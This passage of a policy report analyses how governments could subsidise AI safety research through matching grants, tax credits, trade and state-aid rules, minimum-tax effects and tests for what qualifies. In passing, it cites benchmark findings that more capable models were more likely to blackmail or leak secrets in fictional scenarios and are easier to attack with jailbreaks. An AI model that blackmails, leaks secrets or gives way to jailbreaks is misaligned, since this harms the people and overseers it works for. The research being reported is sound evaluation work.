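Suppose a company gives a laboratory credits that would cost customers £100 million. The service costs the company £40 million to provide, and the laboratory would have paid £60 million for it if given cash instead. The government matches the gift one for one.

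| How officials value the credits | Public match | Company's share of the real cost |
|---|---|---|
| At the price customers pay | £100 million | 29% |
| At what the laboratory would have paid | £60 million | 40% |
| At what they cost the company | £40 million | 50% |

Only the last method gives a true one-for-one match, but officials would find it hard to apply because only the company knows its costs. The credits cost the company little more than electricity if its chips would otherwise stand idle, but nearly the full price if it has to turn away paying customers. Frontier developers are often short of chips, so the true cost could be well above £40 million. American rules for federal grants allow donated supplies to count toward a match at up to their market value. Market value is easy to check for laboratory equipment, but harder for AI credits, because AI companies set their own prices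 and often give large customers discounts.

Computing credits are less useful to a laboratory without the staff to use them. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia pledged computing worth $250 million over five years to British AI safety research. According to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026), the recipients include new laboratories led by Oxford University and University College London, and British cloud companies will supply the computing on terms not yet settled. The pledge averages about £37 million a year, while the public funder UKRI is initially giving the two laboratories about £8 million each. The laboratories share the computing with other researchers, but they may still have too few people to plan experiments that would use their share. Resolution's grant addresses this problem by making $52 million of the total depend on how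 well hiring goes and how much computing the organization needs.

Credits also tie researchers to the donor. A group that builds its tools around one company's models will probably buy from that company when the credits run out, so part of the gift is marketing. The donor could withdraw access after an unwelcome finding, which is a serious risk for safety research. But access to an unreleased model may be worth more to a safety researcher than cash, since nobody sells it.

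A government could avoid most of these difficulties by matching only cash and accepting computing credits without matching them, though this would discourage some useful gifts of computing. A less strict rule would match credits only after researchers had used them, at a discount fixed in advance, and require the company to pay some of the salaries in cash.

### Matching that rewards broad support

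An ordinary match leaves open which projects should get the money. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes letting developers decide through their own contributions, with a larger public top-up for projects that several of them support. The public money would come from a compulsory government insurance program, which would charge developers a fee for each large training run based on experts' estimates of how likely it was to lead to a disaster. Reducing the risks would lower developers' future fees, so they would have a reason to fund research that did so.

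The top-up follows a formula that Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl published in 2019, known as quadratic funding. If *n* contributors give a project *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on up to *c*ₙ, the project receives a total of

*F* = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

and the government pays the difference between *F* and what the contributors gave. The table shows four ways in which a project could raise $5 million of private money.

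| Private contributions | Total for the project | Public top-up | What one more private dollar adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer gives $5 million | $5 million | None | $1 |
| Two give $4 million and $1 million | $9 million | $4 million | $1.50 from the larger giver, $3 from the smaller |
| Two give $2.5 million each | $10 million | $5 million | $2 |
| Five give $1 million each | $25 million | $20 million | $5 |

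A project that only one developer wants gets no public money, presumably because it mostly benefits that developer. Suppose instead that five developers would benefit equally from a new test for dangerous abilities. Each gets a fifth of the benefit, so without a match each would give far too little and hope the others paid. Under the formula, an extra dollar from any of them adds $5 to the project. Each developer therefore keeps giving until another $5 of research is worth only $1 to it, and therefore $5 to all five together. The project ends up with the amount the five would have chosen as a group.

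But the formula counts only what the research is worth to the contributors. People who might be harmed by an AI accident don't contribute, so their interests count only if the insurance fees make developers care about them. Without the fees, developers would mostly support research that improves their products, and the match would magnify that preference. The cost is also hard to predict. A government with a fixed budget would have to scale down every top-up. If it could afford only half of each top-up, an extra dollar from one of the five would add $3 instead of $5.

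Collusion is a bigger danger. Suppose five developers each give $5 million to a different project that benefits only the developer funding it. None of the projects gets a top-up, and together they receive $25 million. If the developers instead agree to each give $1 million to all five projects, each still spends $5 million, but every project now receives $25 million, and the government pays $100 million for research of no wider value. A single developer could get a similar result by splitting its $5 million among five companies that it secretly controlled.

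Trout recognizes both dangers and says the system would need basic defenses against them. With so few frontier developers, officials could examine every contribution, but a small group can also make a secret deal more easily. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic already work together on safety, and an honest agreement to support the same project would look much like a trade of favors. Trout would let both developers and research institutions propose projects. If only outside researchers could receive the money, as in most of the Alignment Project, developers would gain much less from trading contributions.

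## Where subsidized research may be done: location rules and trade law

In 1995 and 1996 the French drug company Laboratoires Fournier paid research centers in several other EU countries to carry out projects, and counted the cost toward its French research tax credit. Tax inspectors disallowed the claim because French law covered only research done in France. Fournier sued, and the European Court of Justice ruled in its favor in *Laboratoires Fournier SA v Direction des vérifications nationales et internationales* (2005), holding that EU countries may not restrict a research tax credit to work done within their borders.

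A government that offers a credit for AI safety research has to decide where the research may be done, because large AI developers employ researchers in several countries. A developer based in San Francisco might spend $600 million a year on safety research there, $300 million in London and $100 million in Paris. The three teams work on the same models and share their results, but each government would treat them differently.

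### Three countries, three rules

France defended its rule by arguing that a country may tie tax benefits to activity on its own territory, that the credit was part of a coherent tax system, that it promoted research, and that inspectors needed to be able to check claims. The court replied that the rule conflicted with the freedom to sell services across borders because it put research centers elsewhere in the EU at a disadvantage. It accepted that promoting research is a legitimate aim, but the French rule worked against the EU's policy of helping companies cooperate across borders.

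The court's point about checking matters most for a safety credit. The court agreed that a tax authority may demand clear proof of what a company spent and on what. But France had refused to look at any evidence about foreign research, even though a company might well have good evidence. This is even more likely for AI research than for drug research, since an inspector in Paris can read the computing records of a team in Berlin as easily as those of a local team, although interviewing the Berlin engineers is harder.

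France has since opened its credit to research elsewhere in the EU and in a few closely associated countries such as Norway. Companies must still pay tax in France to claim it, so the ruling does not require France to support a German company's laboratory in Germany. Britain has left the EU, so France can exclude work done in London.

The United States has no such obligation. Its research credit excludes foreign research, and companies must spread their deductions for foreign research over 15 years but can deduct domestic research at once. At a 5% interest rate, the slower deduction is worth about 15 cents per dollar of research instead of 21. If the San Francisco parent pays for the London and Paris teams, the delay costs it about $24 million on a year's spending of $400 million. It can avoid this by letting its British and French subsidiaries pay for the work and own the results, but then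 more of its profits may be taxable in Britain and France.

Britain partly restricts tax relief for research done abroad. Since April 2024 a company can claim for research it contracts out abroad only if the work needs conditions that do not exist in Britain and that it would be wholly unreasonable to recreate there. Research on a foreign volcano would qualify, but a company cannot claim just because wages are lower abroad or British engineers are scarce. The restriction covers contractors and agency workers, but not a British company's own employees who work abroad.

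| Credit offered by | San Francisco team | London team | Paris team |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| United Kingdom | Rarely, if contracted out | Covered | Rarely, if contracted out |
| France | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, as is work the French company buys elsewhere in the EU |

### Why countries compete for research

A laboratory brings well-paid jobs and the income tax on them. Its researchers may later start companies nearby or teach at local universities. Governments also fear that companies will leave for countries with more generous incentives. By 2017, 30 of the 36 OECD members gave research special tax treatment, up from fewer than half 25 years earlier, according to *Cross-border effects of R&D tax incentives* (Knoll, Riedel and colleagues, 2021).

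For an extra dollar of qualifying research, a profitable developer gets about 6 cents from the general credit in San Francisco, 15 cents in London and 30 cents in Paris, where the rate drops to 5% once a company's research spending passes €100 million. Suppose Congress adds a 25% credit for safety research done in the United States, which raises the San Francisco rate to about 31 cents. If the developer then moves $100 million of safety research, a third of its London work, to San Francisco, its credits on that work rise from $15 million, paid by the British government, to $31 million, paid by the US Treasury, while the total amount of safety research stays the same.

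Minnesota introduced a research tax credit in 1982, a year after the US federal one, and 32 states had one by 2006. Wilson (2009), in *Beggar Thy Neighbor?*, compared research spending in each state from 1981 to 2004 with the cost of research there and in nearby states. When a state raised its effective credit rate by one percentage point, companies eventually did 3 to 4% more research there and 3 to 4% less elsewhere, leaving the national total essentially unchanged.

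The evidence that state credits shift research between states is stronger than the evidence that they add nothing to the national total. Wilson's estimates of the effect on the total were very imprecise when the model allowed for a separate nationwide shock each year. The precise estimate near zero comes from models that used a steady time trend and national output instead. Researchers can also move between states more easily than between countries because they don't need a visa.

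Wilson pointed out that the state credits might be unconstitutional, for much the same reason that the French credit was illegal. The US Supreme Court has held that a state may not discriminate against interstate commerce by giving local business a direct commercial advantage. In 2006 the court dismissed a challenge to an Ohio investment credit because the taxpayers who sued had no standing, so it never ruled on whether the credit was constitutional. The rule against discrimination applies to states but not to Congress, which can limit a federal credit to American research.

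Knoll and colleagues looked for the same shift between countries. They followed 1,151 multinational companies at 2,793 sites in 26 European countries from 2000 to 2012, and measured research at each site by its patents, adjusted for quality. They compared this with an index of what a research project must earn before tax to break even. An index of 1 means no subsidy, and 0.9 means a subsidy of roughly 10 cents on the dollar. When the index rose by 0.1 in a site's country, patents at that site fell by about 9%. They rose by about the same percentage when the index rose by 0.1 at the company's other sites. The two effects cancel out, so an equal subsidy everywhere would have changed very little.

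The economists shuffled which sites belonged to the same company 5,000 times to check that this was not a coincidence. Fewer than 5% of the shuffles produced an effect as strong as the real one. The shift was larger between nearby sites and at companies that do a lot of research. A British safety credit would therefore be more likely to draw work from Paris than from San Francisco. Government grants seemed to shift research too, though that estimate is less precise.

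The percentages cancel out only on average. In an example by Knoll and colleagues, a company gets 100 patents a year from one site and 10 from another. A subsidy cut at the larger site reduces its patents by 8.6 and adds only 0.9 at the smaller one, so the total falls by 7.7. By the same percentages, a new subsidy at the smaller site would add about one patent there and remove more than eight from the larger site, which no company would choose. The study is good evidence that companies move research for tax reasons, but its figures can't be used to predict what a particular developer would do. Patents are also a poor measure of AI safety research, which developers mostly publish as papers.

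### When the benefits go abroad

Relocation does less harm with AI safety research than with most other research. If a car company moves its engine laboratory from France to Spain, France loses the skills and probably some of the later production. If our developer moves its Paris team to San Francisco and the team publishes a better way to detect deception in AI models, French users are as safe as they would have been if the team had stayed. France still loses the jobs and tax revenue, and American taxpayers have paid for research that was already happening. The move reduces the safety benefit only if the developer keeps the method secret or some of the Paris researchers quit instead of moving.

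Raabe, Riedel and Voget (2023) found that tax breaks for ordinary research in one country also spread useful knowledge to others, although relocation works against this. Location rules affect how much of the research goes abroad. Several countries have "patent boxes", low tax rates on income from patents. Schwab and Todtenhaupt (2021), in *Thinking outside the box*, found that their effect on other countries depended on whether companies had to do the underlying research in the same country. Without that condition, a patent box in one country led companies to do more research elsewhere.

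For safety, that could be an argument for dropping location rules. The best person for a project may live in Paris, and Americans would benefit from the result just as much. But a government still has to justify the cost to its own taxpayers. Suppose a safety project costs $10 million and is worth $8 million to the developer, so a 25% credit of $2.5 million would make it worthwhile. People outside the company would gain $7 million:

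- Americans: $2 million
- British people: $0.5 million
- French people: $0.5 million
- everyone else: $4 million

The world as a whole would gain a net $5 million, but the US government would be paying $2.5 million for $2 million of benefit to Americans, so it has a reason to decline. If the team worked in San Francisco and brought the United States another $1 million in taxes and local expertise, the credit would be worth paying. A location rule can therefore persuade a country to fund research that mostly helps foreigners. Without it, governments face the same problem as companies, since each would rather use safety research that somebody else paid for.

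The calculation is different for a very rich country that fears a catastrophe. If safety research made a disaster less likely, the benefit to Americans alone could justify the whole cost, and they would have little reason to mind that others benefited too.

### EU limits on state aid

EU countries also face limits on how much of a company's research they may pay for. They may not give state aid, meaning an advantage to selected companies that distorts trade within the EU, unless EU rules allow it or the European Commission approves it. France's general research credit does not count as state aid, because companies in any industry can claim it. A credit for AI safety alone would be harder to classify. France could argue that any bank or software firm that studied AI safety would qualify, but the Commission could answer that a handful of AI developers would get nearly all the money.

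If the credit did count as aid, France could still pay it without individual approval, provided it stayed within the limits of the EU's General Block Exemption Regulation. For a large company these are:

| Type of work | Example in AI safety | Share of costs the government may pay | Share if the company publishes its results widely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental research | A theory of how neural networks come to pursue goals | 100% | 100% |
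| Industrial research | A new way to detect deception, tested on research models | 50% | 65% |
| Experimental development | Building the detector into a product | 25% | 40% |

Smaller companies can get more, up to 80% for the last two types. A 25% safety credit would just fit within the limit in every row, as long as the company received no other state aid for the same costs. The government could offer a higher rate for published work, which would help compensate the company for the benefits that go to others. It could not forbid the company to use the results in other EU countries.

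The regulation also caps aid per company, per project, at €55 million for fundamental research, €35 million for industrial research and €25 million for experimental development. Above those amounts, the Commission has to approve the aid. A 25% credit on the Paris team's $100 million budget would be $25 million, below all three caps even if the whole budget went into one project. The regulation was due to expire at the end of 2026, so these figures may change.

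Britain now has its own subsidy law, which sets general principles instead of fixed percentages.

### The world trade rules

Other countries can challenge a subsidy at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its agreement on subsidies, in force since 1995, counts tax revenue that a government gives up as a subsidy, so a safety credit would qualify. The agreement bans outright any subsidy that depends on exports or on using domestic goods instead of imported ones. Paying only for safety experiments run on American-made chips would break the second ban, but requiring researchers to work in the United States would not, since that doesn't require the company to buy American goods.

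Any other subsidy is open to challenge only if it is specific to certain companies or industries and harms another country's producers. A credit is normally not specific if its criteria are neutral and every company that meets them gets it automatically. But the judges can also look at who receives the money, so a safety credit open to everyone could still count as specific if three AI developers collected 90% of it.

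The agreement originally let governments pay up to 75% of the cost of a company's industrial research, and up to 50% of the cost of the early development that followed, without risking a challenge. This exemption lapsed at the end of 1999 because governments did not agree to renew it, and research subsidies have had no special protection since. In 2012 the WTO's appeal judges upheld a finding that American research subsidies to Boeing had harmed its European rival Airbus.

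A similar case over AI safety is unlikely because the agreement covers goods, and companies mostly sell AI models as an online service. The agreement could matter for a maker of robots or self-driving cars, whose safety research might help it sell a physical product abroad. The WTO's appeals body has also been unable to hear cases since December 2019, because the United States has blocked the appointment of new judges.

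The WTO's services agreement, also from 1995, has no comparable subsidy rules. It required governments to negotiate some, but they have not agreed on any. Some governments have promised foreign suppliers equal treatment in particular service industries, and the promise can extend to subsidies unless they reserved the right to favor their own companies. Even where the promise covers subsidies, a government need not pay suppliers for work they do abroad. The subsidy rules in the 2020 trade agreement between the EU and Britain do cover services. If a French safety credit seriously harmed a British AI company, Britain could respond under that agreement.

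Trade law is a bigger constraint on the credit that Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose for customers who buy certified AI systems. If only American systems could earn the certificate, the credit would break the ban on local-content conditions for AI sold inside a physical product. For online services, it could conflict with commitments to treat foreign and domestic suppliers equally. Opening the certificate to foreign systems avoids both problems and suits Arbel's aim of influencing foreign developers.

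### The 15% minimum tax

Since 2024 many countries have applied a minimum tax of 15% to companies with annual sales of at least €750 million. If the tax a company pays in any one country is less than 15% of its profit there, it owes a top-up tax.

Some tax credits can push a company below the minimum tax rate. A credit that can only reduce a tax bill lowers the amount of tax counted, and so lowers the company's rate. A refundable credit counts as extra profit instead, which hardly changes the rate, as long as the government pays any refund within four years. Credits that companies can sell on an open market are treated similarly.

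In January 2026 governments softened the rule for credits without a cash refund. The OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026) lets companies add part of such a credit back to the tax they are treated as having paid, up to 5.5% of their payroll in the country or of the yearly depreciation of their equipment there, whichever is larger.

Suppose France introduced a 25% safety credit and our developer's Paris subsidiary had $100 million of profit, a 25% tax rate and a $40 million payroll. If the subsidiary spent $100 million on safety research, it would earn a $25 million credit. The table leaves out France's general research credit and a small deduction for payroll and equipment.

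| Form of the credit | Tax counted | Profit counted | Tax rate | Top-up tax | Credit the company keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refund, 2025 rules | None | $100 million | 0% | $15 million | $10 million |
| No refund, 2026 rules | $2.2 million | $100 million | 2.2% | $12.8 million | $12.2 million |
| Refundable | $25 million | $125 million | 20% | None | $25 million |

France charges its own top-up tax on profits earned there, so in the first row the French government would pay a subsidy of $25 million and take back $15 million of it. Refundability therefore helps both companies that owe no tax and profitable ones whose effective tax rate would otherwise fall below 15%. A developer that makes a loss in a country generally owes no top-up tax there.

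The 2026 allowance covers only generally available credits. The OECD excludes a credit that the law limits to companies large enough to pay the minimum tax, so a credit reserved for the biggest AI developers might not qualify. It also excludes credits that depend on officials' discretion. Officials may confirm in advance that a project meets published criteria, but using a panel to pick the best proposals would probably disqualify the credit.

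The United States objected to other countries taxing the profits that its companies earn at home, and since January 1, 2026, groups based there have been able to opt out of most of the system. So far, only American companies have this option. EY's *OECD releases Side-by-Side Package on Pillar Two Global Minimum Tax* (2026) explains that they still pay the top-up taxes that countries charge on profits earned within their own borders. Our developer therefore owes no top-up tax on its American profits, even if an American safety credit cuts its tax rate there to 6%, but the table above still applies to its Paris subsidiary.

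The result would be different if the same developer were based in Paris. Suppose it earned $1 billion in San Francisco and owed $210 million in American tax, which a nonrefundable credit reduced by $150 million. France could then charge up to $90 million in top-up tax on the American profits, or $68 million if the developer had an American payroll of $400 million and used the new allowance. According to Mondaq, groups based outside the United States can still owe top-up tax on lightly taxed American profits. A nonrefundable American safety credit would therefore be worth much more to an American developer than to a European one with a laboratory nearby.

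The side-by-side arrangement may not last. The European Commission applied it across the EU without amending the EU's minimum tax law, according to KPMG's *European Commission publishes notice in support of Pillar Two Side-by-Side Package*. *The GloBE Side-by-Side System and Its Legal Implementation in the EU*, a 2026 journal article, questions whether EU law allows this. Britain published draft legislation in July 2026, backdated to the start of the year, according to *UK publishes draft legislation to implement the OECD's Side-by-Side Pillar Two package* (2026). Governments will review the arrangement by 2029, including whether it gives some companies an unfair advantage. A ten-year safety credit would still be running after that review, so a refundable credit is the safer design.

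### Credits that several countries share

Governments could stop competing by agreeing on a common credit. In the simplest version, each would pay the same rate on safety research done within its borders. At 25%, the United States would pay our developer $150 million a year, Britain $75 million and France $25 million. The safety credit would give the company no reason to move anyone, and no government would have to check work abroad. The general research credits would still differ, so Paris would remain the cheapest place to hire.

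Under mutual recognition, each country would instead accept research done in the others. The San Francisco parent could then claim for all three teams, and the United States would pay the whole $250 million. The company could hire wherever the best people are, but the cost would fall on the country where it books its spending, and it can move its bookings more easily than a laboratory. The countries would need a rule to stop the London subsidiary and the American parent from both claiming for the same work. They would also have to trust each other's inspectors. The *Fournier* judgment shows that a country can demand good records without insisting on local work, but EU tax authorities already have a legal duty to help one another, and an agreement with the United States would have to create a similar duty.

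A third option is for governments to split the cost according to how much each country benefits. In the earlier example, the United States would not pay $2.5 million for a project worth $2 million to Americans. If it paid about $1.7 million, and Britain and France about $0.4 million each, all three would gain more than they spent. Grants suit this better than tax credits because governments can pay into one fund, as with the Alignment Project, which supports teams in eight countries. EU countries can also jointly fund an "important project of common European interest" beyond the usual state aid limits. They may cover up to the full amount the project would otherwise lose, and the companies have to share results beyond the countries that pay. Capping aid at that loss comes close to paying only for research that would not otherwise happen, although officials have to rely largely on the companies'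 own forecasts.

Studies of relocation by Wilson and by Knoll and colleagues suggest that an equal subsidy everywhere leaves total research unchanged. If so, three countries that adopted the same credit would gain almost no additional research. But both studies measured research as a whole, so neither could detect a company moving engineers from capability work to safety work at the same site. British evidence also shows that smaller companies responded clearly to tax relief, though some of the work may have come from abroad.

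The agreement would not need many members. If Britain and the United States alone shared the $2.5 million in the example, they would break even, and if France joined, the three would come out slightly ahead. China and everyone else would get the published results free, at no extra cost to the members.

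## Deciding what counts as AI safety research

Whether one country funds a safety credit or several share the cost, someone has to decide which research qualifies. This is harder for AI safety than for rare diseases because the same experiment often makes a model both safer and more useful.

### Alignment research that became product development

Safety techniques other than training on human feedback have also turned into product development. *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI*, a 2025 essay from the AI company AE Studio, lists ten newer methods that researchers often present as safety work and that also improve performance. One trains a model to criticize wrong solutions instead of copying right ones. A model trained this way matched the mathematical reasoning of models trained on far more data.

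The essay recommends government support for alignment research, including a share of the computing in data centers on federal land for "capability-friendly" research. Such research is close to the worst target for a subsidy because companies already have a commercial reason to do it. A reader asked whether the government could tell when a company presented capability work as safety work.

Even specialists can't always tell which research counts as AI safety. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that "there is no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research". They sorted company papers mainly by title and abstract, and put each one in the category that fitted best. That is good enough for a survey, where a misfiled paper shifts a percentage slightly, but the same mistake in a tax claim could be worth millions of dollars.

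### Safety scores that rise with capability

The best-known evidence on the problem is *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which examined whether the models that do well on safety benchmarks, or standard tests, are simply the more capable ones.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chatbots on 12 tests of general ability, such as math problems and common-sense reasoning, and rescaled them so that each test counted equally. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for 71% of the variation and gave each model a single capability score. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark and compared the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% no relation, and −100% the reverse order. For comparison, pairs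 of general ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%.

| What a higher score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Gives better answers to moral questions | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Gives answers that people tend to prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33% |
| Resists jailbreaks, prompts written to get past its safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31% |
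| Is less inclined to agree with whatever the user believes | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Knows less that would help someone make biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they studied mostly tracked general ability. They call it safetywashing when a developer presents gains on these benchmarks as progress on safety. A developer can also report only the part of a test that suits it. On BBQ, a test of social bias, scores on questions with a clear answer had a 77% correlation with capability, while scores on deliberately ambiguous questions had a −37% correlation. Google DeepMind had reported scores on the clear-answer questions as a safety measure, although BBQ's creators included those questions only for comparison.

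The models in that study are old now, but later work points the same way for some kinds of benchmark:

- *PropensityBench* (2025), which scores how readily models use dangerous abilities in fields such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of only about 0.10 (10% on the scale above) between general quality and safety.
- Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models. Those that knew more were more likely to blackmail or leak secrets in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safety, though the link was weaker in a larger group of models.
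- *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which uses scenarios about human rights, found that going from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 added 0.71 points for capability and took away 0.09 for avoiding harm.
- *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks for AI systems that act on their own. Several reported early evidence that more capable models were easier to attack or misbehaved more.

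In contrast, *LPS-Bench* (2026) found that among agents that operate a computer, more capable models generally planned long tasks more safely. So scores on tests of what a model knows tend to rise with capability, while tests of how it behaves under temptation or attack give mixed results.

A subsidy should favor the safety problems that bigger models don't solve. If truthfulness scores rise whenever a company trains a larger model, a subsidy for truthfulness research mostly pays for progress the company would have made anyway. But a high correlation between capability and safety scores doesn't prove that capability made the models safer. The companies with the best models may also spend the most on safety training, which *LPS-Bench* gives as one likely reason for its result. A rule that denied the credit to every topic with a high correlation could exclude research that had worked.

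### Five tests for a project

A tax authority could judge a project by its purpose, topic, method, result or cost category.

The simplest test to apply is the purpose of the research, but it is also the easiest to pass, because a company that wants its chatbot to make fewer mistakes can truthfully say that mistakes cause harm.

Defining AI safety research by topic requires a list of topics, and lists differ a lot. The eight areas proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation include fairness and privacy. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to sort 69,290 conference papers and classified those two subjects as ethics rather than safety. By that narrower definition, safety grew from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Silva criticizes the narrow definition for leaving out racial harm.

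Small changes in wording also affect what qualifies. The group's memo describes fairness research as finding and reducing discriminatory outcomes. In Haykel's explanation of the same plan, it means ensuring that "all users enjoy comparable benefits", which could cover making a chatbot better at Portuguese. The Singapore Consensus, a research agenda that an international group of AI experts published in 2025, covers assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling them after release. Evaluations fit clearly within it, but have no clear place on the group's list. However, its purpose is to set research priorities, and "building trustworthy systems" could describe most of what an AI company does.

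A test by method determines whether the work is research at all. The OECD's *Frascati Manual*, the standard that governments use for research statistics, requires work to be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and recorded so that others could use or repeat it. These criteria exclude routine testing and the cost of running a finished safeguard. They do not separate safety research from capability research, since good capability research also meets all five.

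A test by result would build on the idea in *Safetywashing* that safety research should improve safety by more than general progress would. One way to write it is

*D* = Δ*S* − *β*Δ*C*

where Δ*S* is the change in a safety score when the company adds the new technique to a model, Δ*C* is the change in the model's capability score, and *β* is how much the safety score usually rises, from one model to another, for each point of capability. Suppose a technique adds 6 points for truthfulness and 4 for capability, and truthfulness usually rises by 1.5 points for each point of capability. Then *D* is zero, and the technique has achieved only what a better model would have. A filter that adds 30 points for resisting jailbreaks and leaves capability unchanged has a *D* of 30.

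The comparison has to use the same model with and without the technique. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers in one field had such a rule and gradually stopped following it. The test also doesn't work for research that lacks a good benchmark. Ren and colleagues left out transparency for that reason, although interpretability is one of the main subjects of company safety research.

The last test is whether the money went to an eligible category of cost, such as the salaries of a safety team. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel favor something like this because an inspector can verify it. But a company decides which team a project belongs to, so it could make more work qualify by changing its organization chart.

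### Eight projects under the five tests

The table applies the tests to eight real projects, as if a frontier developer had carried out each one and claimed the credit. The last column gives a judgment based on the economic case for a subsidy, which is strongest for research that mainly protects people outside the company.

| Project | Purpose | Topic | Method | Result | Cost category | Should it count? |
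|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability tool: steering a model by adjusting features found inside it (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | In part |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation: *PropensityBench* (2025) | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Jailbreak filter: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, except the cost of running it |
| Reward modeling: RAG-Reward (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on the team | No |
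| Agent reliability: a model that checks each step of its reasoning (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on the team | No |
| Protection of model weights: Anthropic's limits on how fast data can leave its systems (2025) | Yes | Yes | Mostly no | No | Yes | New techniques only |
| Alignment training: OpenAI's deliberative alignment (2024) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | The extra cost only |
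| Automated safety research: Resolution (2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | The safety experiments only |

Every project passes the purpose test, so that test is useless on its own. Almost every project also passes the topic test, which is least clear about the evaluation, one of the projects that most deserve a subsidy.

RAG-Reward shows how easily product work can qualify as safety research. It scores the answers of a chatbot that looks up documents, and developers can use the scores to train the chatbot to invent fewer facts. Most lists count this as alignment, but any company selling a search assistant needs it. Having a model check its own reasoning raises the same problem because it also makes the model better at math, and only the result test excludes either one.

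But the result test also excludes *PropensityBench*, because measuring a danger doesn't reduce it. Evaluations would need an exception. It would have to be conditional, because a company can use a test of hacking ability to train its models to hack better.

Protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, matters for safety because a thief could remove the safeguards. But companies already have a strong reason to protect their most valuable property, and much of the work is installing known security tools, which the method test correctly excludes.

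Deliberative alignment teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. One commenter on the AE Studio essay thought OpenAI had probably used the same training method to improve reasoning. If so, adding the rules is safety research and the rest is capability research. Resolution's project is also hard to classify, because an AI agent that can run alignment experiments can probably run capability experiments too. A developer could therefore claim the cost of building a general research agent by pointing to the safety work the agent did first.

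Requiring a project to pass on topic, method and result together would classify five of the eight cases correctly. It would wrongly reject the evaluation and leave the interpretability tool and the automated research undecided. This is much better than using any one of the lists alone, but the two undecided cases are expensive kinds of research.

### Splitting shared costs

After officials agree that part of a project counts, they still have to decide how much that part cost. Suppose a developer spends $100 million training a model, including $8 million for an extra stage that teaches it safety rules. Twelve of the 60 engineers on the project belong to the safety team.

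| Way of dividing the cost | Amount that qualifies | 25% credit |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose, if officials call the run a product | None | None |
| Share of engineers | $20 million | $5 million |
| Extra cost of the safety stage | $8 million | $2 million |
| Main purpose, if officials call the run safety research | $100 million | $25 million |

Extra cost is the best of these rules because it approximates what the company would have saved by leaving out the safety work. A company can still inflate this cost by moving other training into the safety stage, such as by mixing coding exercises with the safety rules. An inspector could compare the stage with a similar one at another company, but few comparable runs exist.

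A safety credit needs a stricter rule for staff time than the general American research credit, which counts all of an employee's wages if they spend at least 80% of their working hours on qualifying research. Under that rule, a company could claim the full $1 million salary of an engineer who spends four days a week on safety and one on capabilities, including $200,000 for capability work. Counting only the hours spent on safety research would exclude that $200,000.

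The existing credit excludes a company's own computers because, as Bloomberg Tax explains, the Treasury wanted to stop companies from renting their own machines back to themselves. A safety credit that covered a company's own chips would need an official hourly price. If that price were close to the market rate, a company could profit by running worthless safety jobs on chips that would otherwise be idle. Jobs worth $10 million at the official price might cost $1 million in electricity and earn a credit of $2.5 million. The risk is smaller with frontier developers, which are usually short of chips, and basing the credit on actual cost would prevent the abuse.

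### What each safeguard would catch

A government could ask an expert body to certify projects in advance, as the FDA does for orphan drugs. The company would then have to commit to a description before it knew which label would save it the most tax. The workload looks manageable. A developer that spends $600 million a year on safety, in projects averaging $5 million, would have 120 projects, and one expert spending three days on each could review them in about a year and a half. Finding independent experts would be harder, because many of the people who understand the work are employed by the companies or want to be. Certification also can't stop a project from changing after it is approved. A team might win approval to study how models deceive people, then spend the second half of the year making the models more persuasive.

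Publication exposes fake or trivial research, but it also reduces the company's lead over rivals. It can endanger the public too, since a test for biological weapons knowledge might contain some of that knowledge. The company could instead publish a summary and give the full results to a government institute. But readers can learn little from a paper about what the work cost, so a company could publish a good study that cost $2 million and claim $20 million for it.

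Time and computing records address that problem. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log every computing job, with its type, user, chips, hours, model and data. They want to slow AI development, and their log would show how much computing goes to capability research. The same log would stop a company from reclassifying past experiments as safety research at the end of the year. It should cost little, because large computing systems record much of this anyway. Its accuracy would still depend on whoever labels each job. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that a cloud provider can see whether a job trains a model or runs one, but that telling safety research from capability research is harder.

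An outside audit checks that the records are complete and that nobody has counted a job twice. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants independent auditors to verify regular reports on how companies divide their computing, ideally with government support. The auditors would need access to a company's most valuable secrets. Dean and Larsen think that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If they mean 6% of a company's computing, that would be precise enough for a rule about capability research, which takes up most of it, but not for a safety credit. Anthropic's whole safety share was about 6% of its research computing, so the audit could miss as much mislabeled work as there was real safety research.

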